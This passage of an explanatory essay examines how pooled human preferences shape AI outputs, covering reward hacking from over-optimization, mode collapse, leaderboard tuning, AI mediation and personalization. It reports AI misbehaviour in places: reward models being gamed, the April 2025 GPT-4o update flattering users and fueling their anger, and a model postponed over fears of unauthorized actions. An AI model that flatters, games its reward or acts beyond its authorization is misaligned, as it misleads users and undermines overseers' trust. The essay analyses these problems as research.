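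In *Hidden Consensus*, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked 20 people in Malaysia which of three answers to each of 107 questions were acceptable, with three people judging each question. They didn't train a reward model. For 79% of the questions, at least two answers were each acceptable to a majority, so picking a single winner would discard other acceptable answers. Chua and colleagues see this as a sign that Malaysians judge answers from several legitimate points of view, for example when they give either 1957 or 1963 as the year of independence.

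The 79% figure doesn't show that by itself. Participants accepted 65% of all the answers, and if they had accepted answers at random at that rate, about 80% of the questions would have had two or more answers with majority support. The participants' written explanations are better evidence for different points of view. In any case, discarding a good answer is a much milder problem than choosing a bad one. For 106 of the 107 questions, a majority accepted the most widely accepted answer.

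### Ratings that record no preference

Every argument so far has assumed that raters have preferences and that their choices show them, apart from occasional mistakes. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that this assumption is often false, especially for questions about values. They draw on Philip Converse's 1964 research, which found that many people asked the same political question months apart gave almost unrelated answers. People who have no opinion may still answer, to be cooperative or to avoid seeming ignorant. Others form an opinion on the spot, and would form a different one if the question were worded differently.

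Raters without a preference do limited harm if they choose at random. Suppose 60% of people with a real preference choose answer A over answer B, and half of all raters toss a coin. A then wins 55% of the comparisons, so its lead in score falls from 0.4 to 0.2, but it stays ahead. But if the raters without a preference tend to favor something irrelevant, such as the answer that looks longer, they can reverse the order. If they pick B 70% of the time, A wins only 45% of the comparisons, even though most people with a real preference prefer it.

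Ghafouri and colleagues looked for inconsistent raters in two sets of human ratings and found that the raters' inconsistency leaned in a particular direction. Removing the most inconsistent raters changed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts and moved average ratings by 13.2 points on a 100-point scale. Removing people at random would also change some close verdicts, so inconsistency may not explain all of the 18.6%. The remaining raters were also not necessarily right. Some people may rate inconsistently because they see both sides of a hard question, and Ghafouri and colleagues agree that such ratings can still contain useful information.

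Many comparisons, like the one about South Africa's president, have a clearly better answer, and raters probably have stable preferences about those. To find the comparisons where they don't, a developer can repeat some questions later, reword them, or change the order of the answers.

Asking raters the same question again won't reveal that they understand it differently. One rater may take "helpful" to mean informative, another emotionally supportive, and a third easy to act on. Each can still answer consistently, so a developer who pools their choices may mistake their different interpretations of the question for disagreement about which answer they want.

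## Optimizing a work for the pooled score

The same formula can give very different results when a council uses it to pick one of four posters and when a designer uses it to search thousands of versions for the highest score. If the formula badly overrates one design in a thousand, the council's four posters probably won't include such a design, but the designer will probably find one, because a search for high scores turns up overrated designs as readily as good ones.

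Suppose the formula predicts residents' marks perfectly for 999 of every 1,000 designs, and these marks follow a bell curve with an average of 5 and a standard deviation of 1. The remaining design has glare that the formula counts as vivid color, so it scores 10 although residents would give it a 1. The designer generates designs at random and keeps the one with the highest score.

| Designs generated | Chance that the winner has the glare | Average score of the winner | Average mark from residents |
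|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.4% | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| 100 | 10% | 7.7 | 6.9 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 9.4 | 3.7 |
| 5,000 | 99% | 10.0 | 1.1 |

Searching through more designs raises residents' marks at first, but after about 60 designs their marks start to fall while the pooled score keeps rising. This is called over-optimization, and researchers often call it reward hacking when it happens in AI training. *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment* (2026) defines reward hacking in image generators as scores rising while people judge the pictures to be worse.

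A long search can still help. Suppose every score is off by a random amount, and these errors follow a bell curve as wide as the one for the marks. About half of the winner's lead over the average design is then real, however many designs the designer tries. More searching therefore still finds better posters, though the improvement is smaller than the scores suggest.

Rare, large errors are therefore more dangerous than frequent, modest ones. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (2025) studies a common method in which a language model writes several answers and a reward model picks the best. The paper's upper limit on the loss from this method grows with the reward model's largest error. In an experiment with a poor reward model, always taking the top answer could lead to over-optimization. A softer rule, which makes high-scoring answers more likely to be chosen but doesn't always take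 the top one, reduced it.

Asking more residents would reduce random errors, but it wouldn't remove habits that residents share, such as rating bright pictures higher when they view them on a phone.

### Accurate scores and poor choices

In the example with the glare, the formula ranks at least 99.8% of random pairs of designs correctly, so a test on such pairs would make it look almost perfect. Liu and colleagues make the same point about reward models. Developers usually test a reward model on comparisons like the ones it learned from, but training the chatbot pushes it towards different answers, especially ones that the reward model scores too highly. High accuracy on the original comparisons therefore doesn't guarantee a good chatbot.

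Accuracy also doesn't measure how far apart the scores are. A reward model could rank every answer correctly but give them all nearly the same score, and the chatbot would then learn very slowly. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves that, for almost any two levels of accuracy, a reward model with the higher accuracy can lead to much slower improvement than one with the lower. A developer who can do only a limited amount of training may therefore end up with a worse chatbot by choosing the more accurate reward model. The result is about slow progress and doesn't show that training will produce something people hate.

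Some reward model errors help training. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) describes a case in which a mediocre answer correctly gets a middling score. The model being trained starts writing that answer almost every time, and because its scores then hardly vary, it takes a long time to learn anything better. If the reward model wrongly gives the mediocre answer a low score, the model being trained can reach the best answer sooner. Other errors can slow training, such as wrongly giving a bad answer a middling score.

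### Music bred by listeners

DarwinTunes searched for popular music using public ratings of each generation instead of a scoring formula. Robert MacCallum ran it with the biologist Armand Leroi and others at Imperial College London, and they published the results in 2012.

New Atlas' *Winners in sonic experiment prosper and evolve, losers become extinct* describes how the experiment worked. The team began with simple computer-generated tones and bred them at random for 100 generations to get a varied population of 100 loops, each eight seconds long. Visitors to a website then rated loops on a five-point scale without seeing anyone else's ratings. Whenever 20 loops had ratings, the program paired up the ten most popular, produced four offspring from each pair, and deleted all 20 rated loops. Each offspring combined random parts of its parents' code, with some random changes.

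By the time the paper came out, 2,513 generations had produced 50,480 loops, and 6,931 people had given 85,533 ratings. That is an average of fewer than two ratings per loop, so a loop's survival often depended on one or two people.

To find out whether the music had improved, the researchers had people rate 2,000 loops chosen at random from the whole history. Average appeal rose quickly for the first 500 to 600 generations and then levelled off. Chord clarity and rhythmic complexity, measured by software, followed the same pattern. By generation 100, both were much higher than in a control population bred without ratings, so listeners' choices had made a difference.

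The researchers think the plateau probably came from how the loops were bred, rather than from thousands of listeners' conflicting tastes leaving only inoffensive electronica. According to Scientific American's *How Listeners Shape the Evolution of Music*, they used chord clarity and rhythmic complexity to estimate where appeal would peak, and found that the loops hadn't reached that point. The most likely cause was that offspring were too unlike their parents, either because random changes damaged them or because the mixing broke up parts that worked well together. MacCallum told New Atlas that an offspring might, for example, get two basslines or two tunes.

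This gets worse as music becomes more complex, as a simplified calculation shows. If a loop's parts belong together and each comes at random from either parent, the chance that they all come from the same parent is 50% with two parts, 25% with three and about 6% with five. Even a single listener with perfectly consistent tastes would have had this problem. Building a poster from separate votes on its features causes similar trouble, except that here the program split up whole works that people had already liked.

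Disagreement between listeners may have slowed progress too, but the plateau isn't evidence that it did. The estimated peak is also uncertain because it is based on only two measurable traits.

The loops didn't become something nobody wanted, either. Their appeal stopped rising but didn't collapse, and because people heard every generation, a loop couldn't keep winning through a flaw in a formula. Leroi found the loops danceable but said "you don't want to listen to them all night". He also suspected that the site attracted ravers who liked that kind of music. MacCallum's team later switched to mixing like parts with like. A human composer would have noticed the second bassline immediately, and *From Beethoven to Beyoncé* cites critics who stress that musicians change music deliberately rather than at random.

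### Favoring the familiar

AI developers rely on a scoring formula based on people's ratings, and the raters seem to share a bias. When two outputs are equally good, raters tend to favor the more familiar one, as research on fluency would predict. *Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) calls this typicality bias.

To test for it, they took 6,874 pairs of answers from a public set of ratings called HelpSteer. The two answers in each pair responded to the same request and had the same rating for correctness. As a measure of familiarity, *Verbalized Sampling* uses the probability of each answer according to a base model, which is a language model that has learned to predict text but hasn't yet had any training on people's preferences. Raters tended to find the more probable answer more helpful. The analysis treats the score as

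score = true quality + *α* × log(probability in the base model)

and estimates *α* at 0.57 with one base model and 0.65 with another, give or take 0.07. If raters had no typicality bias, *α* would be zero.

One of two equally correct answers may still be clearer, and clearer writing may also be more probable. Some of what the study counts as bias could therefore be a reasonable preference for better writing.

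Training can turn even a small bias into a large loss of variety. Ideal training with any reward model multiplies each answer's starting probability by exp(score/*τ*), where a larger *τ* keeps the model closer to where it started. If the score includes typicality bias, the bias raises the starting probability to the power 1 + *α*/*τ*, where *α* is the strength of the bias. Suppose a base model knows five equally good jokes about coffee and *α* is 0.57.

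| Joke | Before training | After training, *τ* = 1 | After training, *τ* = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most typical | 40% | 53% | 98% |
| Each of the next two | 20% | 18% | 0.9% |
| Each of the last two | 10% | 6% | 0.01% |

These numbers are illustrative, since the size of *α* depends on the rating scale and the study averaged log-probabilities over the words in an answer. But the pattern is similar to the paper's example, in which a chatbot is asked for a coffee joke five times and each time tells the same one about a coffee that got mugged.

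Because all five jokes are equally good, someone who asks for only one loses nothing. People notice the repetition when they ask again or compare jokes with a friend. Researchers call this mode collapse, and it can happen even when nobody dislikes any single output.

Collecting more ratings would not remove the bias. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) notes that even a perfectly estimated reward can preserve it. The paper's own experiments, however, concern training on example texts, where the outputs sometimes became more varied than the texts they were meant to match, depending on the model and the data.

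*Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) summarizes research in which training on examples preserved variety, while direct preference optimization reduced it. After preference training, repeated answers to the same question all had essentially the same meaning for between 40% and 79% of the questions in TruthfulQA, which tests whether models give true answers. A user may want the same answer every time to such questions, so this result is much weaker evidence that stories or jokes have become less varied.

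The model can still produce the other jokes. Zhang and colleagues suggest asking a chatbot for five jokes along with their probabilities. In creative writing, this approach made outputs 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse as asking for one at a time, and recovered about two-thirds of the base model's diversity. Asking for probabilities may not add much to this gain. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) tested the original version of this prompt against a plain request for many answers, using simple questions. With a Llama model, 100 answers to the plain request covered 92% of the possible answers, compared with 89% for the original prompt. With GPT-4o, the figures were 93% and 78%.

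### Similar answers from different models

A user whose chatbot repeats itself can try another, but that helps only if the other one gives different answers. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, tested this with 100 real requests that allow many good answers. They had 25 models each write 50 answers to every request, then used another program to score how similar the answers were in meaning, on a scale where 1 is identical.

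In 79% of cases, a model's answers to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8. Answers from different models were nearly as similar, averaging between 0.71 and 0.82. Two models from the Qwen family wrote exactly the same motto for a social media page about success and wealth. When asked for a metaphor about time, most models compared it to a river.

High similarity scores can be misleading because any two answers to the same request share a topic and often a format. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) found that between 20% and 32% of pairs that answered the same request with different ideas also scored above 0.8. Pairs in the original study scored above 0.8 two to three times as often, so some repetition remains after allowing for shared topics and formats.

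Schaeffer and colleagues also collected 750 metaphors about time from 15 newer models. Jiang and colleagues had described two groups of answers, rivers and weavers, with shares of 90.2% and 3.3% in a set of their data. In the new sample, some answers offered several comparisons. A river appeared in 80.5% of the answers, and sculptors (18.4%) and pickpockets (16.4%) were both more common than weavers (13.6%). There were also many rarer comparisons, such as a glacier. Time was one of the least varied of the twelve topics that Schaeffer and colleagues tried.

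They are right that two groups is a poor description, but at least four out of five answers used a river, which is still very repetitive. It is harder to say whether people would do better, because time as a river is an old human metaphor and neither study asked a comparable group of people to write a metaphor for time.

The studies also don't show that pooled preferences caused the repetition. Jiang and colleagues mention shared training data and AI-written text in that data as possible explanations. *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?* (2026) traces a story that chatbots often write, about a lighthouse keeper named Elias, to documents the models learned from. Raters may not have introduced Elias, but preference training could still have made him more common.

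Jiang and colleagues got better evidence about ratings by having 25 people judge each of 750 answers. People often disagreed about an answer, but the answers often got similar average ratings. Reward models matched these averages less well when the answers were about equally good or when people disagreed. Some of that drop is unavoidable, because chance affects the ratings more when answers differ little in quality. It still matters for training, because if the reward model scores one of two equally popular answers higher for no good reason, the chatbot will learn to write that one and neglect the other.

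All this is evidence that works become more alike, which can happen even as their ratings rise. In a 2024 study by Doshi and Hauser that *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* cites, help from AI improved the ratings of individual stories but made the stories more alike. That help may not benefit an editor reading a hundred submissions, even though it benefits someone reading a single story.

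Critics often call such writing "slop". *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* reports a measurable definition of slop as phrasing that is orders of magnitude more common in AI text than in human text, including favorite character names, clichés about the senses, intensifiers and formulaic constructions. Unlike the time metaphors, this definition includes a comparison with human writing. But how often a phrase appears doesn't determine whether a reader will like it, since someone who has never read about a character named Elias may like him very much.

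### The glossy look of AI images

Many people complain that image generators give everything the same style, with bright colors, waxy skin and blurred backgrounds. In 2025 the company Krea released FLUX.1 Krea, an image model designed to avoid this. Krea gives three reasons for the shared style, which the blog post *the rise of opinionated models* (2025) quotes at length. One is that developers concentrated on technical tests, such as whether a model can render text properly or show a horse riding an astronaut, and neglected variety of style.

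Krea also blames the way developers choose training images. Many use LAION Aesthetics, a program that scores how attractive a picture is. Krea found that its scores were strongly biased toward bright images, soft textures, blurry backgrounds and pictures of women. A developer who keeps only the highest-scoring pictures therefore trains the same biases into the generator.

To illustrate the problem of merging tastes, Krea imagines one user who loves high-fashion photography and another who loves minimalist drawings. A model trained on either user's choices could serve that person well, but one trained on both would be "not biased enough to make either party happy", which is again a compromise between groups. The example is plausible, but it is hypothetical, includes no measurement of user satisfaction, and comes from a company with a competing product. The blog's author, a single critic, compared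 Krea's model with OpenAI's on three photographs and judged OpenAI's first image more accurate but Krea's more appealing.

*Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards* (2026) provides more systematic evidence that image scores reflect raters' habits. It tested how reward models score faces with the caption "a photo of a face". Four models trained on human preferences gave higher scores to more attractive faces, although the caption didn't mention attractiveness. Many of these models started from CLIP, a program that matches pictures to captions, and the paper concludes that the pattern emerged only with preference training. A fifth model, ImageReward, showed less of the bias. Its raters' instructions had put the least emphasis on personal taste, which suggests that careful wording can reduce it.

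A preference for attractive faces does little harm when someone chooses between two portraits. But if a developer trains a generator to maximize scores that reflect this preference, a request for a tired bus driver may produce someone with a fashion model's face. *Bias at the End of the Score* (2026) reports a more serious effect. When researchers optimized pictures of diverse people with two reward models, the people in them converged towards looking White. Optimization also made images more sexualized. These pictures would be wrong for someone who had asked for something else, even if raters found them attractive.

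*Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that each of the scoring programs it studied added its own bias and that all of them failed to penalize structural flaws in pictures. Combining several scores might reduce the individual biases, but it wouldn't fix an error they all share. The researchers instead trained an extra score to detect such flaws.

None of this shows that most people dislike the glossy look. If they did, a generator without it should do well in public votes, and there is some evidence that one can. Black Forest Labs' *FLUX.1 Krea [dev]*, the company's announcement of a model it developed with Krea, reports good results in human preference tests. *Krea 2 Technical Report*, by Lee, Millon and colleagues, reports that Krea's next model is among the top ten image generators on the Artificial Analysis leaderboard. Krea used aesthetic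 scores for that model only to remove extremely poor images, partly because a scoring program may reject deliberate blur. These results suggest that a generator can please many people without aiming for the highest aesthetic score, but they don't isolate the effect of the glossy look, because the models also differ from their competitors in other ways.

### Tuning for public votes

Public leaderboards give developers another pooled score to aim for. On LMArena, visitors ask a question, see answers from two unnamed chatbots and vote for the one they prefer. In April 2025 Meta announced that an experimental version of its Llama 4 Maverick model had come second. Meta had optimized that version for conversation, and it tended to give long, chatty answers full of emoji. The downloadable version was different and came 32nd when LMArena tested it.

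Many commentators found the experimental version's answers ridiculous, but the voters had preferred them. The episode is good evidence that a developer can gain votes through style, but it does little to show that people disliked the result. Voters saw each answer only once, though, and someone who uses a chatbot all day might tire of the emoji. Users complained about flattery in a GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew the same month.

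A developer can also gain from luck. Singh and colleagues reported in 2025 that Meta had tested 27 private versions on LMArena before releasing Llama 4. If 27 versions were equally good and their scores had random errors of the same typical size, the highest score would be about two standard errors too high on average. The developer could correct this by collecting new votes on the top-scoring version, but more votes wouldn't correct for voters' shared preference for emoji.

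### When readers prefer the AI's version

People sometimes prefer AI writing to human writing when they don't know which is which. In a 2024 study, Brian Porter and Edouard Machery used poems by ten well-known poets, from Chaucer to Dorothea Lasky, and poems ChatGPT wrote in their styles. When 1,634 people guessed which were which, they were right 46.6% of the time, slightly worse than chance. Another 696 people rated the AI poems higher for qualities such as rhythm and beauty. They gave poems lower ratings when told that AI wrote them, so some of the dislike people express for AI poetry may be about its origin.

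Porter and Machery think the AI poems did well because they were simpler and easier to understand. Most of the participants were not experts, and some of the human poems are hard to follow on a first reading. The result is a strong objection to the idea that nobody wants preference-tuned writing, but it doesn't settle whether people would enjoy a whole book of such poems. The study also can't show whether preference training made the poems better or worse, because it compared ChatGPT with famous poets and not with the same model without that training.

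The popularity of preference-tuned chatbots is weaker evidence. Hundreds of millions of people use them, but mostly for help with work, questions and everyday writing, where a familiar style does little harm. Many would presumably put up with a style they found dull if the answers were useful.

In 2025, Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon ran blind comparisons of passages written in the styles of award-winning authors. Expert readers strongly preferred passages by trained human writers to those from ordinary chatbots, while other readers had mixed views. After the researchers fine-tuned ChatGPT on the complete works of individual authors, experts preferred the AI passages for both stylistic fidelity and writing quality, and other readers shifted in the same direction. The experts had apparently disliked the chatbots' usual style, since they liked AI prose that imitated one particular author.

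## Testing the result and choosing between one version and several

Suppose ten people rate a poster from 1 to 5 and all give it a 3. Five of them give a second poster a 5, and the other five give it a 1. Both posters average 3. But if each person already owns a picture they would rate 4, nobody would replace it with the first poster, and five would replace it with the second. The average doesn't distinguish a work that nobody would choose from one that half the people would.

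In an office that all ten share, though, the first poster might cause fewer arguments.

Ten ratings are also too few to show that nobody wants something. If none of ten randomly chosen residents gives a poster a 5, as much as a quarter of the town could still love it, at the usual 95% confidence level. If none of a hundred does, that limit falls to about 3%.

### Checks on a finished work

| Check | Worrying result | Likely problem |
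|---|---|---|
| Ask people whose answers did not shape the work | They like it much less than the score predicted | The work fits the first raters' chance answers or an error in the formula |
| Have people use the whole work in its normal setting | Their ratings fall after the first impression | The parts clash, or the appeal wears off |
| Count the top ratings | Plenty of 3s and 4s, hardly any 5s | The work is bland |
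| Compare the ratings of different groups | Each group prefers a different alternative | The work is a compromise between tastes, or suits only one of them |
| Compare the work with each person's own favorite | Most people would gladly swap | Sharing one work costs people a lot |

A work can pass one of these checks because of a fault that another check would reveal. New judges who look at a poster on their phones will probably like bright colors as much as the first judges did, so they need to see it at full size in the station. Comparing groups helps only if the council has found the right groups, and those groups may not differ by age or income.

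The last check measures how much residents lose by sharing one poster. If every resident could have their favorite of the four station posters, their marks would average 9.4. Bridge averages 8.5 across the whole town, a little under a point lower. Skyline would lower the average by about two points and Carnival by about five. If the council chooses Bridge, it has little reason to pay for a second poster. Residents may still dislike everything on the shortlist, so the council should also ask whether they would prefer a bare wall.

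### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days because it was sycophantic, meaning it flattered people and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* attributes this to too much attention to short-term feedback. A second post, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), describes the training and tests in more detail.

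OpenAI trains its models with several reward signals at once, for qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It also changed how the model used fresher data and its memory of earlier conversations. Each change looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. The company's early assessment was that together the changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that the thumbs ratings probably made the sycophancy worse because users sometimes favor agreeable answers.

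A small change in the weights can do this. Here are two answers, with invented scores, to someone who asks about a bad business plan.

| | Main signal | User feedback | Total, weighted 80/20 | Total, weighted 60/40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frank answer | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| Flattering answer | 0.7 | 1.0 | 0.76 | 0.82 |

Both signals are the same in the last two columns, and the main signal still counts for more than user feedback, but training would now favor flattery.

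Before release, OpenAI ran the updated model on fixed sets of test questions, and the results generally looked good. It also ran an A/B test, giving the new model to a small number of users and comparing their feedback and usage with other people's. These users seemed to like it. Some expert testers, who spend time talking to each new model, said its behavior felt slightly off, but they were more worried about tone and style, and none explicitly reported sycophancy. OpenAI also had no test designed to detect sycophancy. The company went with the users' response and released the update, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

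OpenAI began releasing the new version on Thursday, April 24, and it reached everyone the next day. By Sunday, the company could see that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday. Besides flattering people, the model had validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

The people in the A/B test apparently preferred this product, at least at first, though outsiders can't tell by how much because OpenAI didn't publish their ratings. The problem was less that nobody wanted it than that people's immediate reactions were a poor guide to what was good for them. Breaking down the ratings by group might not have helped, because someone whose anger the model encouraged could well have clicked thumbs-up.

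The testers' unease turned out to be justified, but one case can't show that developers should generally trust experts over users. If testers feel that something is slightly off before most launches, they will sometimes be right by luck, so OpenAI would have to count the false alarms too. A vague warning is still a good reason to take another week to find its cause, and the delay would have done the company very little harm here.

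OpenAI promised to let concerns about a model's behavior block a launch even when the A/B tests look good, to add tests for sycophancy, and to let some volunteers try models earlier. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), published that August, reports that the company also scored answers for sycophancy and used the score as a reward signal in training. On test conversations, GPT-5's main model scored 0.052, compared with 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o (lower is better). In early tests with real users, sycophantic answers became 69% less common among free users and 75% less common among paying users.

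The first comparison is weaker evidence because OpenAI had trained GPT-5 to do well on this kind of score. The fall among real users is more convincing, though it still depends on OpenAI's definition of sycophancy. In October 2025 the company reported an update to how ChatGPT responds to people in distress, a related problem. According to OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), more than 170 mental health experts helped with the work, which reduced unsatisfactory responses by 65 to 80%.

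NPR's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026) reports that OpenAI postponed GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026 after its researchers raised concerns about the model's behavior. The model had become more persistent at completing tasks, and the company worried that it might take unauthorized actions. This problem differs from flattery, but the decision is closer to what OpenAI promised in 2025 than to what it did in April of that year.

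### One statement that a group can accept

A single version can do well even among people who disagree, if its makers know what each person thinks and let them all respond to a draft. The best evidence comes from the "Habermas Machine", an AI mediator built at Google DeepMind. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues tested it with 5,734 people in the UK (*AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, 2024).

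Members of a small group each write down their opinion on a political question, such as whether to lower the voting age. A language model drafts many possible group statements. A reward model then predicts how each member would rank them, and a voting rule combines the predicted rankings to pick a winner. The members criticize the winning statement, and the system uses their criticisms to write a better one. The system keeps each person's opinion separate until the vote instead of training on an anonymous pool of ratings. The people the statement is meant for also get to judge it as a whole.

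Participants preferred the AI's statements to those of human mediators about 56% of the time. This lead is modest, and the mediators in the main comparison were other participants given the job, so the result doesn't show that the system can beat a skilled professional. People also rated the AI's statements as clearer, more informative and less biased. A mediator could easily win agreement with a statement too vague to object to, and the rating for informativeness is some evidence that the system didn't do this.

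Tessler and colleagues also found that groups were less divided after AI mediation, whereas people who only read one another's opinions did not move closer together. This makes the result harder to interpret, since people may have endorsed a statement because it captured what they already thought or because reading it changed their minds. Persuasion isn't necessarily a fault in a discussion, but a council that wanted to know its residents' original views would need to ask for them before the mediation began.

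The same team replicated its findings in a virtual citizens' assembly whose members were demographically representative of the UK. Independent evidence is scarcer, and a follow-up essay, *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026), notes that relatively little empirical work exists on how well language models support deliberation.

Tessler and colleagues trained the system to maximize the group's approval, and most of the published criticism concerns that goal. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) summarizes an objection by Volpe, who argues that Habermas never thought deliberation should aim at consensus, and another by Palomo Hernández, who argues that the choice of target, training data and voting rule builds in a view of what deliberation is for. A blog post in Communications of the ACM's *Computation and Deliberation* accepts the statistics but argues that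 AI should support the relationships people form with one another when they deliberate.

These objections matter more for a citizens' assembly than for a poster, because people who must keep governing a town together may benefit from arguing face to face even when it produces a worse paragraph. But none of the objections is evidence that participants disliked the statements.

It also helps that the statements don't have to be anyone's favorite, since each participant would presumably rather sign their own opinion. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* defines common ground as propositions that people accept for the purposes of a conversation, without necessarily holding them as deep beliefs. Unlike a painting, a statement can also report where the group agrees and where it disagrees, which is more useful than hiding the disagreement.

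### A small slate

If one work can't please everyone, the makers can offer a few and let people choose. The works with the highest averages don't always make the best set. Suppose the station has room for two posters and each resident looks only at the one they prefer. With Bridge and Market, which have the two highest averages, residents' marks for their preferred poster would average 9.0. Carnival is the worst of the four posters on its own, but Carnival and Bridge together would do slightly better, at 9.1, because eight people love Carnival and the other thirteen can look at Bridge instead.

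A second poster raises the average by 0.6 points. A third raises it by only about 0.3 more, to 9.4, and a fourth adds nothing because nobody ranks Skyline first. So a short slate can capture most of the benefit of giving everyone their own favorite.

Sara Fish, Paul Gölz and colleagues use a similar idea, which they call generative social choice, to summarize the opinions of a large group in a few statements. *Habermolt* (2026) describes their contribution as a guarantee that the chosen statements represent opinions proportionally. With 21 residents and three posters, each poster should represent seven people. The council first looks for the poster with the highest minimum mark among its seven strongest supporters. Carnival can be chosen first because eight people give it a 10. The council assigns seven of them to Carnival and repeats the search among the other fourteen residents. The seven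 who rank Bridge first can be assigned to Bridge. If the leftover Carnival supporter is one of the five who rank Market second, the last seven residents can be assigned to Market, which they all give a 9.

The procedure keeps near-copies from taking every place. If the designer had submitted three versions of Bridge with almost the same average, picking the three highest averages would have given the station three bridges. In the real method, a language model writes new statements during the search and predicts how much each person would agree with them, so the slate isn't limited to a list that somebody drew up in advance.

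The guarantee ensures only that if seven residents would all give some possible poster at least a 9, at least one of them gets a poster they rate 9 or higher. The other six might not, and a group of six has no guarantee at all. In practice the slates seem to do much better than this minimum. In an early version of the work, 93 of 100 people in a survey about personalizing chatbots felt "mostly" or "perfectly" represented by a slate of five statements.

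OpenAI arrived at something like a slate by trial and error. When it launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed GPT-4o (the earlier version, without the April update), then brought it back because some paying users preferred its warmth and conversational style. In *Retiring GPT‑4o*, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would remove the model permanently that February, because only 0.1% of users chose it each day. By then people could pick a style such as "Friendly" for the newer models and adjust how warm and enthusiastic the models were.

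Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in Fortune that some users were revolting over GPT-4o's retirement, partly because they found the newer model cold. OpenAI had reported 500 million weekly users in April 2025, and 0.1% of that would be half a million people. The 0.1% figure probably understates how many people liked GPT-4o, since many never change a setting. Still, a company can't keep every old model running forever, and a menu of styles is a reasonable way to serve most of the people who would miss one.

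### A version for each person

In *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, Gârbacea (2026) argues that developers should go further and adapt a chatbot to each user, because training on pooled preferences serves an average user who may not exist. An expert and a beginner who ask the same question need different explanations, and neither is wrong about what would help.

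The paper describes pooled answers that satisfy everyone only partly. But in its example, 60% of raters prefer direct answers and 40% prefer caveats. The paper predicts that the model will become direct, so personalization would help only the minority.

Developers can personalize a model in several ways. They can put a description of the user's preferences into the text the model reads before it answers, which requires no further training. They can train a small add-on for each person and leave the rest of the model unchanged. Or they can divide the reward model into a part that everyone shares and a part for each user.

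The shared part is useful because one person provides very little data. Suppose people's ideal sweetness for lemonade has a standard deviation of 2 points around the town's average. People describe their tastes imprecisely, so suppose also that each person's answers have a standard deviation of 4 points around their real ideal. The table gives the average squared error when a company guesses one person's ideal.

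| Answers from that person | Using the town's average | Using only their answers | Using the best blend |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 16 | 3.2 |
| 4 | 4 | 4 | 2.0 |
| 16 | 4 | 1 | 0.8 |

When a company has only one answer from a person, relying on that answer alone works much worse than relying only on everyone else's. The best blend gives the person's own answers a total weight of 20% when there is one, 50% when there are four, and 80% when there are sixteen. Pooling is therefore a sensible starting point for someone new, and the company can personalize more as it learns about them.

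The evidence that personalization helps is mixed. Gârbacea cites gains of 15 to 30% on LaMP, a benchmark with tasks such as writing a headline in a particular journalist's style. LaMP measures how closely the output matches what the person wrote or chose. A close match is a reasonable sign that the model has learned their habits, but it doesn't show whether they would like the result better.

Shashidhar, Mishra and Kotecha (2026), in *Exploring Re-inforcement Learning via Human Feedback under User Heterogeneity*, tested an approach that needs fewer resources, using real raters. They sorted 21 people who had compared summaries of Reddit posts into two groups with similar preferences, and trained a reward model for each group. The two models predicted choices correctly 53.2% and 52.7% of the time, compared with 52.1% for one pooled model. Guessing would be right 50% of the time, so none of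 the three had learned much, and the experiment is weak evidence of what better models could do. Gopinadh and colleagues found a much larger gain, but they used simulated raters who had been given distinct tastes.

Cost is probably the easiest objection to answer. Gârbacea cites a system that serves thousands of small add-ons from a single graphics processor. The danger of flattery is harder to dismiss. If a company trains each person's chatbot on that person's clicks, it could repeat the mistake of the April 2025 update for each user separately. People noticed that mistake within days, partly because everyone had the same model and could compare what it told them. A chatbot that flatters one person in the way that person enjoys might keep doing it for years.

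A chatbot with information about someone's weaknesses could also manipulate them, or gradually change their preferences to suit its maker. Gârbacea replies that imposing the majority's preferences on everyone is a form of manipulation too. That seems to stretch the word, because a bland default may be annoying, but its maker can't use it to exploit a particular person's fear of illness. The proposed safeguards are more persuasive. They would let users see, correct and delete what the system has learned about them, and let outside auditors inspect it.

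Isolation is the other main worry. If everyone's chatbot confirms what they already believe, people may end up with too little shared knowledge to argue productively. Pooling carries the opposite risk. Gârbacea cites research in which essays that stayed neutral on disputed questions became nearly 70% more common after people had used language models extensively. Part of the pleasure of novels and songs is sharing them. The respondent who wanted Jay-Z to write their biography might love the book but would struggle to find anyone to discuss it with.

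### Protecting the worst-served group

Developers who have to train a single model can maximize the satisfaction of the worst-off group instead of average satisfaction. Souradip Chakraborty and colleagues proposed this in 2024 as MaxMin-RLHF. Their method sorts raters into groups by their choices, fits a reward model for each group, and then trains the language model to raise the lowest group score. They reported that it improved results for minority groups by more than 33% without worsening results for the majority. The groups were artificial, such as one that wanted positive movie reviews and another that wanted short ones, so the experiments show that the method can work when groups are clear and their wishes are compatible.

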